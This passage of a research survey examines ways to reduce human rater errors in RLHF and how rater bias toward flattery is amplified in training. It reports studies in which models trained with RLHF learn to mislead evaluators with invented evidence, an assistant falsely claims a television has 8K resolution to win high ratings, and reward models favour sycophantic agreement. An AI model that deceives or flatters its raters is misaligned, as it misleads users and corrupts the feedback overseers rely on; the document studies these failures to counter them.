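A cheaper option is to pass written arguments between workers who never meet. Schaekermann and colleagues describe MicroTalk, a system by Drapeau and colleagues that showed annotators a counterargument from someone who had chosen a different label and let them reconsider. It produced better labels than independent annotation, even after accounting for cost.

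### A chatbot as the other person

Khadar and colleagues replaced the human partners with a chatbot built on Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They instructed it to ask Socratic questions about people's reasoning without drawing on outside knowledge. Each of 133 Americans labelled one review and one sentence from the earlier study, discussed both with the chatbot, and could then change their answers.

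Accuracy on the sentences with known answers rose from 53.5% to 64.8%, based on only 71 answers. The table separates these answers by whether the sentence really expressed the relation.

| | Before the discussion | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Relation present, and the person found it | 18 of 26 | 17 of 26 |
| Relation absent, but the person reported one | 25 of 45 | 16 of 45 |
| Correct answers in total | 38 of 71 | 46 of 71 |

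People became much less likely to report a relation that wasn't there and only slightly less likely to find a real one. Their d′, which measures how well they distinguished sentences that expressed the relation from those that didn't, rose from about 0.36 to 0.77. But they also became stricter about reporting a relation, which raised accuracy because most of the sentences didn't express it. If people had become strict enough to make 16 false reports with no change in d′, accuracy would still have risen to about 59%. So roughly half of the gain in accuracy may have come from strictness, though all these estimates are rough because there were so few answers.

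The chatbot may have encouraged this. It sometimes wrongly told people that a sentence had to state the relation explicitly. Similarly, a chatbot that misstated a developer's guidelines could lead many raters to make the same mistake.

The study also had no group that reconsidered without the chatbot, so Khadar and colleagues compared their results with the 2018 data, in which accuracy barely changed. The two sets of workers came from different websites, seven years apart, and the newer group had two items to think about instead of ten. The earlier comparison groups suggest that reconsidering alone achieves little, but they can't show what these 133 people would have done without the chatbot.

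The discussion raised the share of answers people were "very sure" of from 57.5% to 85.3%, but about a third of the answers that the researchers could check were still wrong. The chatbot's most common type of message was approval of the person's label, and one participant compared the chatbot to an echo chamber.

It meant people didn't have to wait for one another, but it didn't save much working time. Participants spent an average of 15.4 minutes labelling and discussing two items, which was longer per item than in the human groups. Most still found the discussions helpful. A newer model would probably follow its instructions more reliably.

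### The risk of conformity

People sometimes change their answer because a colleague has convinced them or because they don't want to be the only one who disagrees, and the developer sees the same revised label either way. Schaekermann and colleagues tried to limit social pressure by using pseudonyms and hiding the other members' revised answers until everyone had decided. But they also promised workers a bonus for each case in which the whole group gave the correct answer, which gave dissenters a financial reason to go along with the others.

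To check for conformity, the researchers looked at groups that had started with two people against one. About half of these groups ended up agreeing on the majority's answer, which the researchers took as evidence that the procedure discouraged conformity. This evidence is weak because the other half included groups that never agreed. A more informative measure would be how often people who were right gave way to two people who were wrong.

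Conformity matters because independent mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose three raters each have a probability p of picking the better answer, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is then right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three annotators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they all follow whoever speaks first instead, the group is right 70% of the time. Its unanimous verdict looks more trustworthy than a split vote, even though independent majority voting is more accurate overall.

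In this example, a discussion that ends in agreement has to be right more than 78.4% of the time to beat a simple vote. Schaekermann and colleagues compared individual workers' answers and did not combine them into votes, so we can't tell from their experiment whether discussion beats a vote. A developer could find out by recording each rater's independent choice before the discussion and comparing the majority choice with the verdict afterward.

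The original votes on matters of taste or value may be worth keeping even when the discussion goes well. If two raters like a blunt correction and one finds it rude, the developer can learn something from that split about how users will react. The raters can resolve any question about the correction's arithmetic together and still vote separately on its tone.

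## Training, later outcomes and tools given to raters

Thinking and discussion can't give raters a fact that none of them knows. If missing knowledge causes most of their errors, developers would do better to give them search tools or training, or to tell them how an answer turned out, than to ask them to think harder. The evidence for this is thin but fairly encouraging. The main danger is that AI-written explanations, probably the cheapest kind of help, can persuade raters of false claims.

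### Evaluators who tried hard and still missed errors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. The models were small and are now outdated, but the experiment is still useful because the evaluators clearly made an effort.

In the main task, 35 freelancers each saw a question about a long story, two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

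| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF hardly improved the models' accuracy, so people were approving more outputs without getting better ones.

The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words. At 240 words a minute, an evaluator would need about 16 minutes to read one, but had only three. The freelancers used all three minutes when judging outputs from the model both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the model trained with RLHF (558 seconds, against 540). A reminder to be careful would not have given anyone time to read the rest of the story. A tool might have helped more, since some of the arguments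 relied on invented evidence, and software can quickly check whether a quotation appears in a text.

#### The dispute over the training

Other researchers later examined the code and argued that the training was unrealistic. During training on story questions, the model saw only the opening of each story, which in nearly nine cases out of ten didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance to earn reward by answering correctly, though it could still earn it by sounding convincing.

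When the critics supplied whole stories, switched to a newer model and changed the instructions, training raised accuracy to about 70%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern also seems to depend on the model or instructions. The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They agree that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people.

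Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often shortens texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitated human judges who have no time to check long documents. They said they had built flaws into the reward on purpose but had never rewarded deception directly.

The critique considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models this misleading. It has less effect on the finding that evaluators accepted many wrong answers even though they were offered a bonus for accuracy and used all their time.

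### Search engines and AI assistants

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a paper from the company Skywork AI. They had the same annotators check three sets of preference data with different amounts of help. They then trained a reward model on each set combined with the same starting data, and averaged each model's scores on several benchmarks.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score | Gain |
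|---|---|---|
| No new annotation | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for that question | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Under the full procedure, annotators had to use a search engine for anything that needed fact-checking and had an AI assistant run any code. They could also consult AI on other questions, but could not let it make the decision.

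The guidelines are the closest thing here to a deliberation prompt, because they mostly told annotators what to look for. They added 0.7 points to the gain from the basic task. Chance might produce a difference almost that large, since reward models trained on the three sets before the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points. The tools and checking procedure added another 2.1 points, which is harder to attribute to differences between the sets.

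Some of that gain may still come from extra thought, because annotators who look up a claim have to notice it first and they spend longer on the answer. No group spent the same time without the tools, so the experiment can't separate the effects of knowledge and effort.

The annotators probably didn't just pass on the AI assistants' opinions. In a related comparison, human annotation raised the reward model's score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for annotation by AI models alone. Newer models might do better on their own.

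This is one company's experiment on one round of data collection, but it is unusually relevant because it measures how the annotators' working conditions affected the reward model, while most studies of raters examine only the labels.

### Learning how the advice turned out

Some answers look good but lead to bad results when someone acts on them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a person who rates advice immediately is rating a forecast of how it will turn out, and that the assistant can influence that forecast.

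Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. A suitable one is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one −1. If the customer believes with probability p that a particular set is suitable, its expected value is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

An assistant that falsely says the set has 8K resolution might raise p from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected value then rises from 0 to 0.8, and the customer gives the assistant a high rating even though the set is worth −1. After the purchase, p is 0 whatever the assistant said.

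To test this, the researchers trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, to give shopping advice. A larger model played the customer and gave feedback. It judged one version's advice immediately, and judged the other's after receiving some information about how the purchase had turned out.

Two hundred people then shopped with one of the two versions. Each had a requirement to meet but couldn't see the relevant product features, so they had to ask the assistant. They rated it on a five-point scale after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

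| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average real benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The assistants' first ratings were almost identical, although one assistant was leading many people into bad purchases. These people needed to see the product to discover the false claims, because rereading the conversation couldn't have revealed them.

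The drop in ratings isn't surprising, since the researchers gave people a requirement and then told many of them that they had failed to meet it. Real outcomes are seldom so clear. The experiment also doesn't show that training on people's later ratings would produce a better assistant, because an AI supplied all the training feedback. It adds some support to Wen and colleagues' general worry, though here too the person judging the model couldn't see the facts.

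Waiting for real outcomes would slow feedback, and it would be unethical to let raters follow bad medical advice to see what happens. Liang and colleagues therefore propose showing raters a simulated outcome. The simulation can be imperfect as long as it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user, because then the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. A rater who liked the congratulatory newsletter might reconsider after reading that an employee had publicly pointed out the mistake. But a simulation of how a quarrel between friends would end is much harder to believe.

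### Teaching raters a standard

Raters can also lack a clear idea of what the developer wants them to judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) tested three ways to address this. The task was a simple driving game on a grid, not text. Participants learned how the game was scored, then watched pairs of short clips of a van and chose one from each pair.

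The researchers wanted people to follow one of two rules. "Score so far" counts only the points from the clip. "Best possible final score" adds the most points the van could still win from where the clip ends. In a simplified version of the game, each move loses 1 point, a coin is worth 1 and the destination is worth 50. Suppose the van starts five moves from the destination. If it drives two moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins, its score so far is 0 and its best possible final score is 43. If it drives two moves towards the destination, its score so far is −2 and its best possible final score is 45. Collecting the coins is therefore better under the first rule, but heading for the destination is better under the second. An algorithm that assumes one rule will draw wrong conclusions from the choices of people who use the other.

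The researchers showed one group of participants the relevant totals beside each clip, taught a second group a rule with worked examples and practice, and changed only the question for a third group. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the intended rule, first without each change and then with it.

| What changed | Score so far | Best possible final score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
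| Totals shown | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better for both rules |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% | Worse for the first rule, better for the second |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better for both rules |
| Question reworded | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better for both rules |

Rewording the question took almost no effort. When the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the share of choices that matched the first rule was ten percentage points higher. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect on the labels, perhaps because people already leaned towards the second rule. Training had larger effects, but the trained participants also saw a question that named the rule, so some of the improvement may come from the wording.

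The researchers judged the learned reward by training reward functions on batches of these choices and counting how often the resulting driver played almost perfectly. They compared the groups by looking at graphs, without a statistical test. In one case, training the raters made many more of their choices match the rule but produced a worse reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the score-so-far rule itself, which may leave too much about the reward undetermined.

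The training and rewording experiments had only nine or ten people per group. The significance tests treated the hundreds of choices these people made as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. People who learned the harder rule and then switched to a new game also reported more trouble concentrating, which is a reason not to schedule long courses just before raters start a shift.

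These results measure whether people follow a rule, not whether they judge well. People trained to judge by the score so far followed that rule even though they agreed with it only moderately (4.2 on a seven-point scale). Training could spread a bad standard just as efficiently. For example, if a developer taught raters to put the user's instructions ahead of correctness, more of them might choose the congratulatory newsletter.

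The difference between the two rules also largely disappears when raters compare single answers instead of judging a series of actions, so the percentages can't predict what training would do for ordinary chatbot feedback. They may become more relevant as developers collect judgments of AI agents that carry out long tasks. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people's choices in that setting also depend on how capable they think the AI is.

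### When AI explains the answer

AI can write reasons for or against any answer in seconds, and a rater who lacks knowledge might learn from them. But raters can benefit only if they can tell good reasons from bad ones.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with common-sense questions, on which almost everyone is an expert. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the expected answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o wrote an argument for this answer and one against it, which was that many people share their bedrooms. After reading one or both arguments, people rated how plausible the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

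The table shows average ratings for the half of the questions that concerned social situations.

| What people read | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.11 | 2.34 |
| An argument for the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 |
| An argument against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 |
| Both arguments | 3.36 | 2.39 |

On half of the questions, a wrong answer with an argument for it scored slightly higher than a correct answer with an argument against it. On the other half, the correct answers stayed ahead, but by only 0.42 points. Even when people read both arguments, the gap between correct and wrong answers was only 0.97 points, compared with 1.77 when they read neither.

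The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so other differences between the two studies may account for part of the change. That doesn't affect the comparison between arguments for and against the same answers, which moved ratings by about a point. Some change in ratings is reasonable, because plausibility depends on circumstances and an argument can mention one the rater hadn't considered. Still, developers should be wary of showing raters an argument for only one side, especially if the same model wrote both the answer and the argument.

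Hiding the AI's verdict might reduce its influence. In *ReasonScaffold* (Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, 2026), four annotators per task labeled 500 remarks from conversations, then reconsidered their labels after reading an AI's reasoning without its chosen label. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.76 to 0.98 for judging whether each remark was positive, negative or neutral, and from 0.73 to 0.85 for spotting opinions.

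The annotators reportedly changed only about 1% of their labels, which is hard to reconcile with such a large rise in agreement. If two annotators each changed 0.74% of their labels, the figure for the first task, they could remove disagreements on at most about 1.5% of the remarks. That would raise kappa from 0.76 to 0.98 only if a single label applied to roughly 96% of the remarks.

Even if the figures are right, they measure agreement, not accuracy. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava themselves cite earlier studies in which annotators adopted wrong AI suggestions.

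Search results can also mislead raters, but they let raters compare sources that the model under evaluation didn't write. AI help is probably safest when it gives raters something they can check, such as a program's output or the source passage for a quotation.

### Paying for accuracy

If raters know enough to judge well but don't make the effort, paying them for accuracy may work better than reminding them to deliberate. A developer can mix in questions with known answers and give a bonus to raters who do well on them.

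Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, worked out which questions suit this purpose. In one of their models, an annotator pays attention to a fraction θ of the comparisons and picks at random on the rest. If an attentive annotator chooses the expected answer with probability q, the overall share of expected answers is

θ × q + (1 − θ) × 0.5

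If q is 0.95, an annotator who always pays attention will give the expected answer to 19 of 20 such questions on average, and one who pays attention 60% of the time will give it to 15.4. If attentive people choose the expected answer only 60% of the time, the averages are 12 and 11.2, and the developer can't tell the two annotators apart. So the developer needs questions whose expected answer nearly every careful person would choose. These must also look like ordinary questions, or annotators will save their effort for the tests.

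In experiments on Prolific, questions chosen in this way revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks. But the bonus also has to make raters more careful, and even careful raters can't earn it if they lack the necessary knowledge. The freelancers in the story experiment earned double when they were right and still accepted many wrong answers.

Developers may also introduce bias when they choose the known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to help select theirs. If such a model gives higher scores to long or agreeable answers, raters will learn from the bonus to favour them too. A developer worried about sycophancy could include pairs in which the correct answer is short or disagrees with the user. The bonus would then also give raters who like being agreed with a reason to set that preference aside.

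### Comparing the options

At the $15 an hour that Palta and colleagues paid, each extra minute spent on a label costs 25 cents. The costs in the table are rough estimates based on that rate, apart from the price of the tools.

| Measure | Errors it could reduce | Added cost per label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompt | Inattention | A cent or two | Many news experiments, but no known trial on choices between AI answers |
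| Reworded question | Inattention, unclear standards | Almost nothing | Weak: nine people per group, in a driving game |
| Training | Unclear standards, some inability | About 1.5 cents for a one-hour course spread over 1,000 labels | Weak: ten people per group, in the same game |
| Search and AI tools | Inability | Perhaps $1.25 for five minutes of checking | Moderate: one company's comparison, with a clear gain in the reward model |
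| Later outcomes | Inability, some liking | High for real outcomes, perhaps 25 cents to read a simulated one | Moderate that ratings change, but no test of training on people's later ratings |
| AI-written arguments | Inability, if the arguments are sound | Up to 25 cents of reading time | Good evidence that they sway people, but little that they improve accuracy |
| Known answers with bonuses | Inattention, some liking | About 5% more labels, plus the bonus | Moderate for detecting carelessness, unclear for reducing it |

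The evidence for improving a reward model is strongest for tools, but they cost perhaps a hundred times as much per label as a prompt. A developer could limit the expense by using tools only for comparisons that depend on a checkable fact. If one comparison in ten does, spending five minutes checking each of those adds an average of only 12.5 cents per label.

Prompts and tools may also work better together, because raters don't look up a claim unless they suspect it might be false. A developer could test this by randomly assigning raters to get a prompt, a search engine, both or neither, then giving them pairs of responses with planted mistakes. If the search engine helps much more when raters also see the prompt, the prompt is worth keeping even if it does little by itself.

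## What fewer rater errors would change in a trained model

How much a model improves when its raters make fewer errors depends on the kind of error removed. Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model, so a model may still learn to flatter after prompting raters to deliberate has removed part of their bias toward flattery.

### From a share of raters to a gap in scores

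Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, to the power x. Equal scores give 50%, and adding the same number to both scores changes nothing.

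Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If a share p of raters prefer A, and the reward model can fit this pair exactly, the best scores are those for which the formula gives p. The gap is then

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a candid one, the gap is ln(1.5), or 0.41 in favour of flattery. At 54% it is 0.16, and at 45% it is −0.20. A 60% preference is plausible for some data, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters in HH-RLHF preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time when the two answers differed.

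### From a gap in scores to a habit

During reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for high-scoring answers but usually penalizes it for moving away from its starting point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the setting β as the penalty for that movement. Without a penalty, the model could settle on a few answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

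Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, work through what perfect training would produce. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), so for any two answers

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

The table uses β = 0.1, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular alternative to training with a separate reward model. The last column is for a hypothetical model that chooses between only these two answers and gave the flattering one 10% of the time before training.

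| Raters who prefer the flattering answer | Gap | Its odds change by a factor of | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 | 87% |
| 54% | 0.16 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 0.13 | 1.5% |

A fall from 60% to 54% is a relative cut of a tenth, like the one Pennycook and Rand found in people's willingness to share false headlines. In this example, the trained model flatters 36% of the time instead of 87%. But it still flatters more than three times as often as it did before training, because most raters still prefer the flattering answer.

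A gain of six percentage points may also be too much to expect. The survey-like figures used earlier implied a gain of about 2.7 points in a forced choice. With that gain, 57.3% of raters would still prefer flattery, and training would raise the odds of flattery 19-fold.

We can estimate how much inattention a prompt would have to remove with the formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk used for raters under strain. Suppose attentive raters pick the flattering answer 45% of the time, inattentive ones pick it 75% of the time, and half of the raters are inattentive. Overall, raters pick the flattering answer 60% of the time. Reducing the inattentive share from 50% to 30% lowers this to the 54% in the table. To get it below half, the developer would have to reduce the inattentive share to less than 17%.

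The value of a partial fix also depends on β. At β = 0.5, which *Direct Preference Optimization* used for summaries, a 60% preference raises the odds 2.3-fold and a 54% preference raises them 1.4-fold, so the prompt has less amplification to prevent. Xiao and colleagues point out that with no penalty for moving away from the starting model (β = 0), even a 51% preference would lead the model to give only the majority's answer. A prompt that lowered the preference from 60% to 51% would then not change the final model.

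### How far real training departs from the formula

These calculations assume that people's choices fit a single scale of scores, that the reward model has enough data to fit every pair, and that reinforcement learning finds the best solution. Real reward models learn from a limited number of pairs and have to generalise to the rest, and the usual training algorithms only approximate the best solution.

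A large change in the odds may also matter little if an answer is rare. If the starting model gives an answer once in a million attempts, a 58-fold increase raises that to only about 58 in a million. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to the same question, one was often vastly more probable than the other under the starting model, possibly because the answers differed in length. The formula is therefore better for comparing interventions than for predicting how often a model will flatter people.

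Changing the rewards in real training can have only a modest effect, as an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows. They trained a small Meta model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rewards from an AI judge. Some of the judge's rubrics emphasised values such as supportiveness or social harmony, and several of these explicitly rewarded agreement. Matching rubrics emphasised the opposite values. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the first kind of rubric agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained with the second.

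That is only a 1.13-fold difference in the odds. The difference was still growing, from 1.7 points after 500 steps to nearly 3 after 1,000, so longer training might have widened it further. The experiment doesn't test the formula directly, because it involved no human preferences and the rubrics rewarded many things besides agreement. The researchers had also picked values they expected to encourage sycophancy. When they picked values at random, the differences went in both directions.

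### When training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a theorem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* about when idealised training makes a model agree more often with a user's false claim. A real model can flatter or correct someone in many ways.

Take all the answers the starting model might give, and calculate exp(r/β) for each. Then average this quantity over the answers that agree with the user, and separately over the answers that correct the user, giving more weight to answers the model is more likely to produce. Training increases agreement exactly when the average is higher for the agreeing answers. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the reciprocal of the β used here.)

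If β is large, so that training changes the model only a little, it is enough to compare the average scores. Shapira and colleagues show that if raters' choices also fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreement increases when ln(p/(1 − p)), averaged over all pairs of an agreeing answer and a correcting one, is above zero. Here p is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair.

If β is small, the highest-scoring answers dominate, and the outcome can be different. Suppose a model has one way to correct a user and ten equally likely ways to flatter them. Raters prefer each of nine flattering answers to the correction 55% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is too gushing, only 5% of the time. Across the ten flattering answers, ln(p/(1 − p)) averages −0.11. Training at β = 5 multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.99. Training at β = 0.1 multiplies them by 6.7, because the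 model drops the gushing answer and gives the other nine more often.

A prompt that only helped raters reject the gushing answer would leave that 6.7-fold increase unchanged. If it instead lowered support for the other nine answers from 55% to 52%, the increase would be only twofold. Raters therefore need the most help with flattery subtle enough to win narrowly, which is discouraging for accuracy prompts because they worked best on the least plausible headlines in the news experiments.

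Shapira and colleagues also looked for this problem in public reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers chose which side each answer took, so these figures don't measure how often the problem arises in ordinary conversations.

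They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. We would roughly expect this, since they used reward scores both to sort the questions into these groups and to choose the answers. But the two steps used answers from different models, so the reward model's leaning at least carried over from one model's answers to the other's.

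#### A penalty for agreeing with false claims

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. In the notation used here, it is

λ = β × ln(average exp(r/β) for agreeing answers / average exp(r/β) for correcting answers)

or zero if the result is negative. In the two-answer example with a 60% preference, λ is 0.41, which cancels the gap and leaves the odds where they started. The researchers proved that, of all the models that agree with false claims no more than the starting model does, this penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training. It should therefore preserve as much as possible of what the model learned from the other feedback.

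Unlike a prompt, the penalty doesn't require most raters to change their minds. But it can only stop sycophancy from increasing. The developer also needs to know which users are wrong and have software that reliably detects agreement. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the penalty in full training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when selecting the best of several answers.

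*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports less consistent results from a related method, which removes the part of a reward model's internal activity that distinguishes agreement from disagreement. The researchers measured how often a user's wrong suggestion led a reward model to favour the wrong answer on questions it otherwise got right. With the method, this rate fell from 36.5% to 16.0% for one reward model on a set of varied questions, but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% for another on maths questions. The method suppresses agreement whether or not the user is right, so these results don't show how well a penalty limited to false claims would work.

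### What random errors do

Many rater mistakes are unrelated to flattery. Wu tested the effect of random errors by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. He then trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, one based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and one based on Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion).

Wu measured the strength of the reward signal as the average difference in score between the preferred and rejected answers in pairs the model hadn't seen. Swapping 16.3% of the training labels halved it for DeBERTa, and swapping 32.6% halved it for Gemma. Accuracy, meaning how often the model ranked the two answers as the human had, changed much less. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the weaker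 reward signal.

The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain the contrast. If 60% of raters prefer an answer and someone swaps a quarter of the labels at random, the preference in the data falls to 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55%. The gap in scores falls from 0.41 to 0.20, but the same answer still wins. Random swaps can't reverse a majority unless they affect more than half of the labels. Halving every gap has the same effect on the trained model as doubling β, so in the ideal case a developer could compensate by halving β.

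With limited data, random errors do more harm than this. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently than when trained on the original labels. Accuracy barely changed because many of the new rankings matched the human choice. The reward model also favoured long answers more, with the correlation between an answer's length and its score rising from 0.16 with no labels swapped to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

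Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. Picking raised these scores by 0.335 when no labels were swapped, but not at all when half were swapped, which leaves no information about preferences in the data. The corrupted reward model's own scores rose anyway, so anyone relying on them would have thought the answers were improving. Wu did not run full reinforcement learning.

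#### Errors on close pairs

Errors on close pairs did the most damage, and raters probably make most of their mistakes on those pairs. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in score, he nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. But Wu reversed every one of the close pairs, whereas a rater who guesses gets about half right, so his test is more like a bias that all raters share than like carelessness.

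*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a more realistic model of distraction, in which the chance that a rater's judgment gets reversed depends on the pair of outputs. If most errors fall on pairs that are close in quality, a developer could use prompts to deliberate only for those.

It is hard to say how close existing datasets are to the error levels at which Wu's reward signal halved. His swaps added to the mistakes already in HH-RLHF, which he estimates at 10% to 15% of labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for the same dataset. Researchers seem to disagree about what counts as a mistake when people's preferences differ, since these estimates are so far apart.

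*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found that reward models trained on graded preferences remain fairly accurate despite a good deal of random error in the labels. Their average score on RewardBench was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels replaced at random, 0.757 with half replaced, and 0.532 (close to chance) with all replaced. A random label favors the correct response about half the time, so replacing half of the labels is roughly like reversing a quarter of them.

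### A prompt or more raters

Instead of prompting raters, a developer could hire more of them and use the majority's choice. The table compares the two options for random errors and for a preference that all raters share, again with β = 0.1. It assumes that a prompt reduces either problem by a tenth and that raters judge independently.

| | Random error rate | Choices favouring flattery | Odds of flattery change by a factor of |
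|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 30% | 60% | 58 |
| One rater with a prompt | 27% | 54% | 5 |
| Majority of three raters | 21.6% | 64.8% | about 450 |
| Majority of three raters with a prompt | 17.9% | 56.0% | 11 |

Adding two raters per comparison reduces random errors more than the prompt does, but it triples the cost, so the prompt could still be better value. With a random error rate of e, the preference visible in the data is 1 − 2e times as strong as the real one, and the number of labels needed to measure it grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². By that measure, cutting the error rate from 30% to 27% is as useful as collecting about 32% more labels. The professional raters timed by He and colleagues spent 57 seconds on a comparison, so a ten-second pause would add about 17%. If the pause cut errors that much, it would be worth the extra time.

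Majority voting amplifies a preference that raters share. If each of three raters has a 60% chance of preferring flattery, flattery wins 64.8% of the majority votes, and the reward model learns a larger gap between flattering and other responses. Recording all three choices as separate comparisons avoids this, but flattery's share stays at 60%. A prompt to deliberate might lower that share if the preference comes from inattention.

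### The size of a fair trial

Suppose raters in a randomized trial with planted faults choose the faulty answer 30% of the time with ordinary instructions and 27% of the time with a prompt to deliberate. Researchers would need about 3,550 independent judgments per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Judgments by the same person are correlated, which raises the number of judgments needed. With 20 judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.05, that number grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 6,900 per group, or roughly 350 raters. At 57 seconds per judgment and $15 an hour, the whole trial would take about 220 hours of rating and cost around $3,300 in pay, not counting the work of preparing the pairs. Detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many judgments.

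In half of the pairs, the correct answer should be the one that agrees with the user. Otherwise, raters who only became more suspicious of agreement would appear to have improved. Researchers who want a reliable result for each half would need to double the size of the trial.

Researchers should also report results by type of fault, because an average can hide the cases that matter most for training. Where 70% of raters already choose the correct answer, training already favours it, and raising the share to 73% changes little. Reducing errors brings larger gains for faults that most raters reward. Distinguishing a 54% preference for a faulty answer from an even split takes about 1,200 independent judgments, so researchers would have to pool many pairs of answers with the same kind of fault.
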